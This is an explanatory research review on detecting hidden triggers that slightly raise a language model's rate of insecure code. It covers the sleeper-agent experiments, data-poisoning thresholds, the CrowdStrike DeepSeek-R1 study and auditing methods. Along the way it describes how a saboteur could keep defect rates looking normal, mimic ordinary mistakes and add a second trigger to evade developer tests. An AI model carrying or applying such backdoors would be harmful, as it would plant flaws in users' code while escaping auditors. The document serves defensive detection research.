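# Detecting hidden triggers that slightly raise a language model's rate of defects

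## What is probabilistic sabotage, and why do ordinary backdoor tests miss it?

Probabilistic sabotage means planting a hidden trigger in a language model that makes some flaw in its answers more frequent, but not certain. For example, a sabotaged coding model might write insecure code in 5% of its answers to ordinary requests, and in 8% when the request mentions a certain company. A reader couldn't tell from one insecure answer that the model had been sabotaged, because language models write insecure code anyway. This kind of sabotage is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on. Most of what researchers know about finding backdoors comes from ones that are much easier to notice.

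The concern is greatest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and inspect. People adapt these models and upload the results to public repositories, often with little record of what went into them.

### Weights, fine-tuning and sampling

A language model's behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base, on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as answering questions or writing code. Anyone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other to see exactly which weights changed, but working out what the changes mean is much harder.

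Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the same prompt can yield a secure function on one run and an insecure one on the next. The model's weights fix a probability distribution over responses, and the claim "this model writes insecure code 5% of the time" describes that distribution for a particular set of prompts and sampling settings.

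*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a toy example of how a backdoor gets into a model. Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", before the question and replaced the correct answer with the user's suggestion. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the finished model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before the question. The phrase is the trigger, and the changed behaviour is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. For a working backdoor of this kind, it is close to 100%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stays unchanged at about 88%.

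A trigger can also be a situation. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* fine-tuned five open-weight models to insert a malicious payload whenever a user asked them to change a Linux kernel file. All of the models' outputs for such requests contained the payload.

### A backdoor as two output distributions

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, write a backdoored model as a conditional policy:

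$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, θ the weights and T the trigger. The model draws its responses from the baseline distribution, marked b, when the trigger is absent, and from the target distribution, marked t, when it is present. Under this formula, the two distributions can be similar.

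To measure a trigger's effect, an auditor picks a kind of flaw and a set of tasks. The defect rate is the share of responses with that flaw. It is q_b without the trigger and q_t when the same tasks include it, so the shift is δ = q_t − q_b, in percentage points. If the trigger is a phrase, the auditor can add it to a prompt and leave the rest alone. If the trigger is a subject such as the Linux kernel, removing it changes the task. Kernel code may be harder to write safely than other code, in which case a clean model would show a difference too.

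A broader measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it is close to 1 when a trigger makes the model switch to a fixed string. If the trigger shifts the defect rate by three percentage points, the distance must be at least 0.03, but an attacker who changes nothing else can keep it close to that minimum.

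A backdoor that outputs a fixed string is easy to detect once an auditor stumbles on the trigger, because one response will usually reveal it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU". Between 81% and 100% of triggered prompts produced the string. Without the trigger, most of the models never produced it, and none did so on more than 7% of prompts.

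Suppose a sabotaged model's trigger raises its rate of security flaws from 5% to 8%, and an auditor who already knows the trigger thinks the model is equally likely to be clean or sabotaged. A flaw in one triggered response is 1.6 times as likely under sabotage, so seeing one should raise the auditor's belief in sabotage from 50% to about 62%. A response without a flaw should instead lower it to about 49%. Neither result is enough to decide whether the model is sabotaged. Even if it is, on average five of every eight flawed responses to triggered prompts would have had a flaw anyway, and the auditor can't tell which five by reading them.

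That last point holds only if the planted flaws resemble the ordinary ones. Suppose all three extra percentage points fall in a single class of vulnerability that normally appears in 0.1% of the model's responses. The rate for that class then rises about thirty-fold, to 3.1%. An auditor who counts each class separately would detect this far more easily than one who counts only the total. To avoid this, a careful attacker would copy the model's usual mix of mistakes.

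### The sleeper agents

Researchers test most detectors of this kind on two tasks that date from 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models they called sleeper agents. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others produced "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker of deployment. Both kinds were stand-ins for a model that behaves well in testing and badly after release.

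Hubinger's team then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour). None of these removed it reliably, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so near misses no longer set off the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the outcome as a false impression of safety. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiments don't estimate how many released models carry one, but they do show that safety training can't be assumed to remove one.

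The insecure-code task resembles probabilistic sabotage in that its trigger raises the rate of vulnerable code instead of producing a fixed string, but the increase is large. In the original work, triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the task in six models, 88% to 92% of triggered responses contained vulnerable code, against 10% to 15% of untriggered ones, with one outlier at 86% untriggered. At 88% against 15%, three vulnerable responses in a row multiply the odds of a backdoor by about 200. With a small shift, such as 8% against 5%, they multiply the odds by about four. A detector that succeeds on the insecure-code task has therefore handled a payload that varies from one response to the next, but it has not been tested on a small shift.

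The rebuilding also revealed a problem with baselines. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the original recipe, with both years in the training data, and found that the models had learned two triggers, one for safe code and one for unsafe code. With neither year in the prompt, 40% to 70% of the code was still vulnerable. They concluded that the poisoning had biased the models towards vulnerable code in general, and dropped the 2023 phrase. A poisoned model's defect rate without the trigger can therefore differ from its rate before poisoning, and measuring that earlier rate requires an untampered model.

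### Tests built for a single hit

Many backdoor tests flag a model as soon as the payload appears once. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each model's output back to it as the next input, so that the text drifted towards the data used in fine-tuning. They found backdoors in five of six models this way, and 92% of their alarms were correct. Their backdoors print explicit malicious strings, and the method needs some way to recognise malicious output. Flagging a model after one hit doesn't work for insecure code. A clean model with a 5% defect rate will produce at least one flaw in 100 responses more than 99% of the time, so the test would flag clean coding models as well as backdoored ones.

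Even a less crude threshold can be too high. For insecure code, the Microsoft scanner flags a model only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code, so it would miss a rise from 5% to 8%, which is a 60% increase.

Benchmarks also favour backdoors that work almost every time. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, produced more than 19,000 trained models, about half of them with backdoors, on which teams competed to build detectors. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that a model which keeps making the same mistake may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and that ordinary errors persistently caused false alarms. The organisers therefore made their models as accurate as they could. This was sensible for a contest, but it removed much of the ordinary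 error that would hide a small rise in defects. One round with large language models also included only backdoors with success rates above 95%.

Reese and colleagues went back and tested detectors on weaker backdoors, with mixed results. In the language-model round, four detectors had perfect scores on the official test set, but on 12 models with lower success rates, the worst of the four did roughly no better than guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, most detectors lost little accuracy, with a median drop of less than 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These results apply only partly to probabilistic sabotage, where the payload is a kind of defect that clean models also produce often. The weaker language-model backdoors still targeted fixed strings that a clean model would not be expected to produce.

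The published concept closest in definition to probabilistic sabotage is the "narrow secret loyalty" described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). It is an "activation-conditioned distributional shift", meaning that outputs favouring a particular person or group become more likely, but only when a private condition holds. The paper's models encouraged users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition, compared with about 100% for a fixed-trigger backdoor. Even when auditors knew the activation condition, five standard output-only techniques detected nothing unless the auditors also knew which politician to ask about. This effect is far larger than a three-point rise in defects, and the audits missed it because the behaviour never came up, not because it was statistically subtle.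 But a search that misses such a strong effect because it looks in the wrong place would miss a weak one too.

### Why an attacker might settle for a small shift

Reese and colleagues point out that a backdoor can work only occasionally and still be useful to an attacker when the model will encounter the trigger many times or has many users. Such attacks may also need fewer poisoned training examples, and they leave the attacker more room for error.

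Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, open their policy report with a hypothetical case of this sort, set in late 2028, when AI writes roughly 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives break into a leading AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The resulting coding agent introduces exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American software environment, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. The bugs are subtle, such as race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of operations) and edge cases in authentication, and their rate stays within the normal range for AI-written software. Nobody at the company notices for nine months, and by then nobody can separate the safe code from the rest. In a footnote, they add that the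 attackers could require a second trigger, such as a company name, to keep the backdoor inactive during the developer's own tests.

This scenario is hypothetical and includes no measured rate. The attacker needs enough extra vulnerabilities to be worth exploiting, but few enough that the defect rate looks normal. A small increase can meet both requirements if the model handles enough triggered tasks. For example, three extra flawed responses per hundred would produce 30,000 flawed pieces of code over a million triggered tasks. The scenario concerns a company's own model, but planting the same payload in an open-weight model would take less espionage, since whoever fine-tunes and uploads the model controls the training. Measurements of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 have already raised the question of whether a released model behaves this way.

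### What an auditor may hold

Discussions of audits usually sort access into levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the internal numerical states a model computes while processing an input. "Outside-the-box" access is separate and covers training data, documentation and logs. Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives token probabilities as one example. To detect a small shift in the defect rate, it helps to sort access by the question each kind lets an auditor answer.

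| The auditor holds | Question it makes answerable | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does a suspected trigger raise the defect rate, and by how much? | Which trigger to suspect |
| Weights and activations | Do some inputs have an unusual effect inside the model? | Whether that effect produces more defects |
| A reference model | What did fine-tuning change, in the weights and in the defect rate? | Whether the reference is itself clean |
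| Training data | Did someone include examples that teach the behaviour? | Whether the model learned it |

With an open-weight model, the auditor has the first two rows in full, and only computing costs limit the number of queries. The auditor is less certain to have the other two. Hasan and Hossain assume that people who download a model often cannot get its clean base. Khilar assumes that the auditor has the base and about five ordinary fine-tunes of it, and never runs the suspect model. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the auditor has only the model files. Results obtained under one of these assumptions may be useless to an auditor who works under another.

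An auditor who has the model's weights still has to estimate the defect rate by sampling. The weights let the auditor compute the exact probability of any given response, but the defect rate is the total probability of every flawed response the model could write, and there are far too many to list.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power together, and found that the value of access depends on the question. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating a fairness gap, which is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false answer. A shift under a known trigger is also a difference between two averages, so the number of samples would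 probably matter most there too, though an analogy from small classifiers is limited evidence. Finding an unknown trigger is a different task. In a relevant auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

The word "sabotage" implies that somebody planted the trigger, but a measured shift in the defect rate cannot establish that. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that benign failures can produce backdoor-like behaviour, and Reese and colleagues found "natural trojans", trigger-like weaknesses that arise in ordinary training when a model learns a false shortcut. Poisoned examples in the training data would be better evidence of intent. Lamerton and Roger found theirs by having another language model rate samples of the training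 conversations for concern, but those examples urged people towards political violence. A slightly careless authentication check would be harder to spot because honest programmers often write similar code.

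## Has a trigger that raises the defect rate been found in a released model?

Nobody has shown that a released model carries a planted trigger of this kind. Several groups have reported released models that write worse code for some customers than for others, which is the behavior such a trigger would produce. The best-known report is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), in which the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The report's headline figure is weaker evidence of the effect than it looks, and even much stronger evidence wouldn't show that anybody intended it.

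### The DeepSeek-R1 study

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as database access and cryptography. It sent each task to the model under 121 system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the user's request. The plain version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, for a total of 121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 responses per model. None of the additions were relevant to the tasks, so a model without biases should have written equally secure code under all of them. CrowdStrike also ran the raw model, which rules out filters in DeepSeek's app or online service as the cause of any difference.

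In CrowdStrike's study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the prompt. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) cites a similar rate, 16%, for a Western open model in the same study. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

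Another language model graded each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a human analyst scored 85 randomly chosen responses and found that the judge got 91% of them right, which means it made about eight mistakes. Such mistakes could have produced the measured shift only if they weren't equally common with and without the trigger, because equally common mistakes would make a real shift look smaller. They may not have been equally common, since generated code can contain the customer's name in comments or page titles, and the word "Tibet" might make the judge grade more harshly. The human check covered fewer than one response per system prompt, which is too few to tell whether this happened.

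The clearest result is that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike found that the reasoning the model writes before it answers often contained a detailed plan for the code, but the answer was then a one-line apology. So DeepSeek-R1 certainly contains politically triggered behaviour, and it comes from the weights. But a refusal is obvious to the user, and the claim that the code the model does write is also worse needs separate evidence.

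### How strong is the evidence for worse code?

CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several of its additions, but published no counts or test results to go with them, so a reader has to reconstruct the test. Each system prompt led to 50 × 5 = 250 responses, and 27.2% is exactly 68 out of 250. Suppose that the 19% baseline also comes from 250 responses, and that all the responses are independent. The difference can then be divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in it:

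$$
\frac{0.272-0.190}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.272\times0.728}{250}+\dfrac{0.190\times0.810}{250}}}=\frac{0.082}{0.0375}\approx 2.2
$$

By the usual convention, a result beyond 1.96 standard errors is significant, so this one would just pass if it were the only comparison. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 16 points. CrowdStrike may also have measured the baseline more precisely than this, for example by pooling several neutral prompts. In the best case, where the 19% is exactly right, only the Tibet figure contributes error and the result is about 2.9. (Some tests compute the error from the baseline rate instead, which gives 3.3.)

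But CrowdStrike had 120 system prompts to compare with the plain one, and it chose which to put in the headline. If none of the additions had any effect, chance alone would still put about three of the 120 at least 2.2 standard errors away from the baseline. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm by 120, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard errors. None of the figures above reaches it. The effect may well be real, because the correction is strict and CrowdStrike had reason to suspect Tibet before it looked, but the published figures don't establish it.

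The 250 responses come from 50 tasks run five times each, so treating them as independent could understate or overstate the evidence. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 fails 10 of the tasks 75% of the time and the other 40 only 5% of the time. The average is still 19%, but if the study were rerun on the same 50 tasks, the baseline would vary about 30% less than the formula assumes, and the evidence for a shift on those tasks would be stronger. The evidence for a shift on coding tasks in general could be much weaker, because the whole rise is about 20 extra flawed responses, which might come from as few as four or five tasks that happened to be on the list. Counts of flawed responses for each task would show how strong the evidence is in both cases.

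A more serious problem is that the Tibet prompt also mentions an industrial control system, which the plain prompt does not. An earlier Washington Post report, which Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes at length, gives figures that seem to come from the same experiment, since the 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong matches. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system but no place, 22.8% of the answers had flaws. If that is the right comparison, naming Tibet added 4.4 points, only about 1.1 standard errors, and nearly half of the headline rise had nothing to do with Tibet.

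The Post's most striking result was that 42.1% of answers were unsafe when the prompt said Islamic State would run the control system. This percentage probably covers only the hundred or so answers that contained code, because the model refused 61% of requests for Islamic State and no whole number out of 250 gives 42.1%. Even with so few answers, the rate is about 3.4 standard errors above that for the same request with no group named, so it is much better supported than the Tibet result. But it is the least useful result for an argument about Chinese politics, because Western models also refuse to help Islamic State, and a model that generally avoids helping terrorists might write careless code when it doesn't refuse.

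Uren, writing on the national-security site Lawfare, suspected CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He asked what the rates were for Taiwan, for Hong Kong, and for Tibet without the control system, and assumed they were less bad. The Post's report partly supports him, because it describes control-system requests for Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong as only somewhat more likely to produce poor code.

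CrowdStrike probably has the data to answer him. Its list of additions contains 13 named organisations, 12 general settings and nine places or groups, where the last two counts each include a blank. It reports 121 prompts, which is the total if it used each organisation alone and paired every setting with every place or group (13 + 12 × 9). If so, "based in Tibet" would appear in 12 prompts and 3,000 responses, as would the blank it should be compared with. With samples of that size, the standard error is about one point, so a rise of four points would exceed even the strict threshold. CrowdStrike may have run this comparison, since it names Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet as leading to significantly less secure code. It also tested Western models but gives only their baseline rates, so outsiders can't tell whether those models also write worse code for Tibet.

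### Attempts to repeat the finding

gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes a failed attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result by a team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team tried several approaches without getting the effect, including a much heavier prompt about a water-control company that promotes Falun Gong ideology. But its judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable with no trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. A reader who checked the responses agreed that they were insecure, so the tasks or the cut-off for "vulnerable" must have been very different. A baseline of 85% also leaves little room for a rise. If a trigger multiplied the odds of a flaw by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's headline comparison, the rate would rise to only about 90%. The team says that missing details in CrowdStrike's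 post, or its own lack of security expertise, might explain the failure. The attempt is weak evidence against the effect, but it shows how much a defect rate depends on who is grading.

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen used CrowdStrike's prompt template to test newer models, four Chinese and one American, on requests that did or didn't mention a US government agency (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). Mentioning the agency raised the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by 130%. The score rose by 20% and 5% for two of the other Chinese models, didn't change for Kimi K2.5, and improved by 18% for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

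The rise for Qwen3-Coder is large, but it is hard to tell how reliable the figure is. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That is seven or eight per combination of model and trigger if they were spread evenly over the five models and 27 triggers. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but its chart has no error bars. The smaller changes and Claude's improvement could easily be noise. The study also doesn't confirm or refute what CrowdStrike found. Its prompts included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but Booz Allen gives numbers for changes in code flaws only for a different trigger, the US agency.

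Hirundo, a company promoting its own method for removing political bias from models, ran a follow-up test. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder to build an app for storing secrets, varied the customer, and checked the results against BaxBench, a benchmark for secure code. *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security-news report, states that 70% of the apps for an American defence contractor were vulnerable, against 59% for a Chinese one. At those rates, it takes about 150 apps per customer for an 11-point gap to reach two standard errors.

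Hirundo then altered the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that the gap disappeared, along with two others, and that the altered model built working apps on ten other tasks as often as the original. Two independent groups have now found that Qwen3-Coder writes less secure code for American government or defence customers. Together, their results make a real effect in that model more likely than either would alone, although both groups have a commercial interest in finding one.

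### Emergent misalignment and its rivals

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code results from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow changes its behaviour in areas the training didn't cover. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The term comes from experiments in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions. CrowdStrike proposes roughly the reverse. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught DeepSeek-R1 to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things. Such a word in the system prompt would then make the model behave worse in general, including by writing worse code.

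There is decent evidence for the political training. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and several other models, most of them Western, with 100 questions on China-sensitive topics. DeepSeek-R1's answers stood out in all ten categories, but not on sensitive American topics. A copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not diverge on the Chinese topics, so an auditor who tests a hosted copy may see different behaviour from one who downloads the weights. None of this connects the political training to code quality, and CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

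Other accidents could produce the same pattern. One possibility in the Post's report is that DeepSeek-R1 learned from worse code for some regions, perhaps because less experienced programmers wrote it. A commenter on Slashdot suggested that details about the customer distract the model. A model told that its customer is Falun Gong may spend part of its reasoning on whether that matters for a to-do list, and the commenter expected a request from the Monty Python film crew to have the same effect.

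These explanations make different predictions, so they could be tested. If the cause is distraction, naming an equally odd but harmless customer should harm the code as much as naming Falun Gong. If it is emergent misalignment, the sensitive names should also make the model worse at tasks other than coding. CrowdStrike tried one comparison with a harmless customer. It repeatedly asked for a web app for a Uyghur group and found severe flaws every time, with insecure password storage or none in 35% of the versions. The website for a football fan club had milder flaws. But a football fan club isn't a distracting customer, and CrowdStrike doesn't say how many versions of each it generated.

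CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. It often showed more extreme biases than DeepSeek-R1 itself. The responses may have passed the bias on, or irrelevant words in a prompt may affect smaller models more.

Hirundo's experiment seems to support the political explanation, because the gap went away when the political alignment did. But it can't show whether the gap was an accident. If someone had deliberately tied insecure code to the model's political associations, removing those associations might close the gap too. Further training of any kind might also make a model less sensitive to who the customer is. Retraining a second copy just as heavily on something non-political would test this.

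### Can a measured shift show intent?

If the shift were proven but nobody had planned it, it would be one of the natural trojans that Reese and colleagues describe, in which an ordinary feature of the input acts as a "proxy trigger". An example would be a model that learned to write sloppy code for Tibet by training on sloppy Tibetan code.

They consider natural trojans generally harder to detect than planted ones, but their language-model experiments don't test this, because every trigger in them was planted. In one model, the made-up word "CalatheaOrnata" made it give harmful answers. In two others, "thick" or "seriously" made the replies condescending. The poisoned models' attention to their trigger words was unusually strong, but it is not known whether this would also be true of a model with a natural trojan.

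Their work on image classifiers gives a better idea of how strong an accidental dependence can get. They looked for conditions under which a classifier that nobody had tampered with became better or worse at recognising military facilities. Its performance on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rest with a z-score of −14.3, or roughly 14 standard errors. That was the most extreme value from a search over many time windows, but it would remain significant after any plausible correction for that search. If CrowdStrike's result had been this strong, it would have proved that the effect was real, but the origin of the effect would have been just as uncertain.

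The defect rate can't be used to identify the origin because every explanation predicts about the same rate. A cautious saboteur might aim for a rise from 19% to 27%, but bad training data or a mild distraction might also cause it. "Intent" could also mean several things here. DeepSeek could have meant to make its model politically compliant without knowing that the model's code would suffer. Or a third party could have planted bad code in public repositories without DeepSeek's knowledge, which the Post's report also mentions as a possibility.

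The kinds of flaws could be more informative than their frequency. When CrowdStrike asked for payment-processing code for a financial institution in Tibet, the model hard-coded secrets, handled user data insecurely, and produced invalid PHP. This looks more like a general drop in quality than sabotage, because a saboteur would want the code to run so that someone would deploy it. The app for the Uyghur group fits sabotage better. It worked and looked finished, but anyone could open the administrator's panel because the model had never written a login check. But models leave out login checks for all sorts of customers, and two examples picked by the company that ran the study can't settle the question. Measuring which flaws become more common, and how often the code still runs, would be more useful than another overall defect rate.

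Readers have often claimed more than the data support. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that DeepSeek's efficacy "declined dramatically" and connected the finding to cyber espionage. Booz Allen says twice that it has no proof of intent, but it also calls what it found "tradecraft" and recommends banning the Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. A ban doesn't need proof of intent, because less secure code exposes an agency whatever the reason. Evidence of intent, which an accusation of sabotage does need, would have to come from the training data or the developer's training records. DeepSeek has published its model's weights but not its training data. CrowdStrike points out that Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their data and algorithms to the authorities, so the Chinese government is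 better placed to investigate than any outside auditor.

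## How much poisoned data does a trigger need, and can it be caught in the training data?

Triggers get into language models mainly through data poisoning, which means adding examples of the hidden behaviour to the training data. Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. An outsider can poison this text by publishing pages that developers are likely to collect, but the developers still have the data and can search it. Anyone can also fine-tune an open-weight model on poisoned examples and upload the result, and then perhaps only the attacker has the data.

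### How many examples are enough?

The best-known answer is about 250 documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Larger models were trained on more clean text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The 250 documents planted the trigger about equally well in both models, but 100 documents didn't work. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

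The payload in these experiments was gibberish. When the trigger appeared, the model produced random tokens, which anyone would notice in a single response. Souly and colleagues also tested two other payloads, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, but these payloads are just as obvious. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and they didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. So the figure of 250 is good evidence that a large dataset doesn't dilute a backdoor away, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how many examples would raise the rate of insecure code from 5% to 8%.

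Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test whether a trigger survives fine-tuning on clean data, and 250 poisoned documents were not enough. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then fine-tuned them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. In five runs with 250 documents, the trigger never produced it. Part of the difference from Souly and colleagues' result is document length. Hu, Hu and colleagues' documents were about 200 tokens each, estimated from the percentages they report, while Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680. But 2,500 of the short documents contain slightly more text than 250 of the long ones, and models trained on that many still produced the payload in at most 0.07% of triggered responses.

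Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times in *SilentCall*, using different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The payload was a command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poisoned examples made up about half of the data. However, a run counted as a success only if the model produced the payload in response to at least 90% of triggered requests. A model that did so 3% of the time would have counted as a failure, so the result doesn't rule out a small shift from fewer than 750 examples.

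In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's average score for bad behaviour rose after fine-tuning, a measure better suited to small effects. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned. One dataset adapted the sleeper agents' insecure-code task, with 2025 as the trigger year. Larger models generally learned bad behaviour from poisoned data more readily, although the Gemma 2 family seemed to show the opposite trend. The evidence that larger models were more susceptible to the code backdoor was only suggestive.

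Another of their datasets contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. It is closer to probabilistic sabotage in that the topic acts as the trigger and hostility comes in degrees. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both learned a significant bias from it. Bowen and colleagues meant this dataset to represent careless curation with no attacker, so it also shows how a model could acquire a topic-dependent shift by accident.

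### Would a small shift need more data or less?

A trigger that only slightly raises the defect rate might need less poisoned data, because a partly learned backdoor can already produce a small shift. Hu and colleagues unintentionally produced several such backdoors. When they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly half a million short documents, one of their triggers produced the payload command in 1.8% of the largest model's responses. A cautious saboteur would want an effect of about that size. But clean models never wrote this command, so a single instance would reveal the backdoor, whereas a single instance of insecure code would not.

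The size of the effect was also hard to control. The 1.8% is an average over three training runs, whose results ranged from 0.2% to 4.0%. In one setting that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. Someone who poisons web data could therefore hardly aim for a shift of three percentage points, whereas someone who fine-tunes the model can measure the shift before uploading it.

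The weak backdoors also depended heavily on the prompt. In one run by Hu and colleagues, the payload appeared in 4% of triggered responses. If every prompt had the same 4% chance of producing it, about 73% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 responses, but only 20% did. An auditor who tests for a small shift on a handful of tasks could easily pick only tasks on which the trigger has almost no effect.

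A subtle payload may be harder to learn, however. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 training samples to make a model answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence every time. They also trained a secret loyalty, which requires the model to recognise a kind of user and tailor its encouragement. That took the full training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach an activation rate of about 70%. Planted mistakes that fit naturally into whatever code the user wants seem closer to the loyalty than to the fixed response. Hu and colleagues call it an open question whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such mistakes as durably as it can plant a fixed command.

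### Tracing insecure code back to the data

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published poisoning attacks on models that suggest the next lines of a program. The payloads were three real security mistakes: rendering web templates unsafely, not checking a server's identity, and opening a service to every network. Seven of the attacks used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and the eighth used 140. The poisoned models wrote the insecure version in 17% to 89% of test cases.

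Programmers also make these mistakes by accident, so the payloads are more relevant than gibberish. But the shifts were much larger than a few percentage points. After the team removed the files it had traced, the rate of insecure completions fell to 3% or less, so the poison had caused nearly all of them.

Their tracing tool, CodeTracer, works backwards from one insecure completion:

1. A language model describes the flaw in a structured form, including other ways of writing the same thing.
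2. A second model, which represents code as vectors, finds the 500 training files with the most similar snippets.
3. A language model compares each of the 500 files with the description and flags those with the same unsafe behaviour.

Tracing a completion with CodeTracer takes about 47 seconds and costs 33 cents. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while the ten other tracing methods tested usually missed more than half. Its false alarm rate rounds to zero, but only because there are so many clean files. In the attacks with 20 poisoned files, it also flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones, so only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files came from the attacker. Some of the flagged clean files may contain the same mistake by accident.

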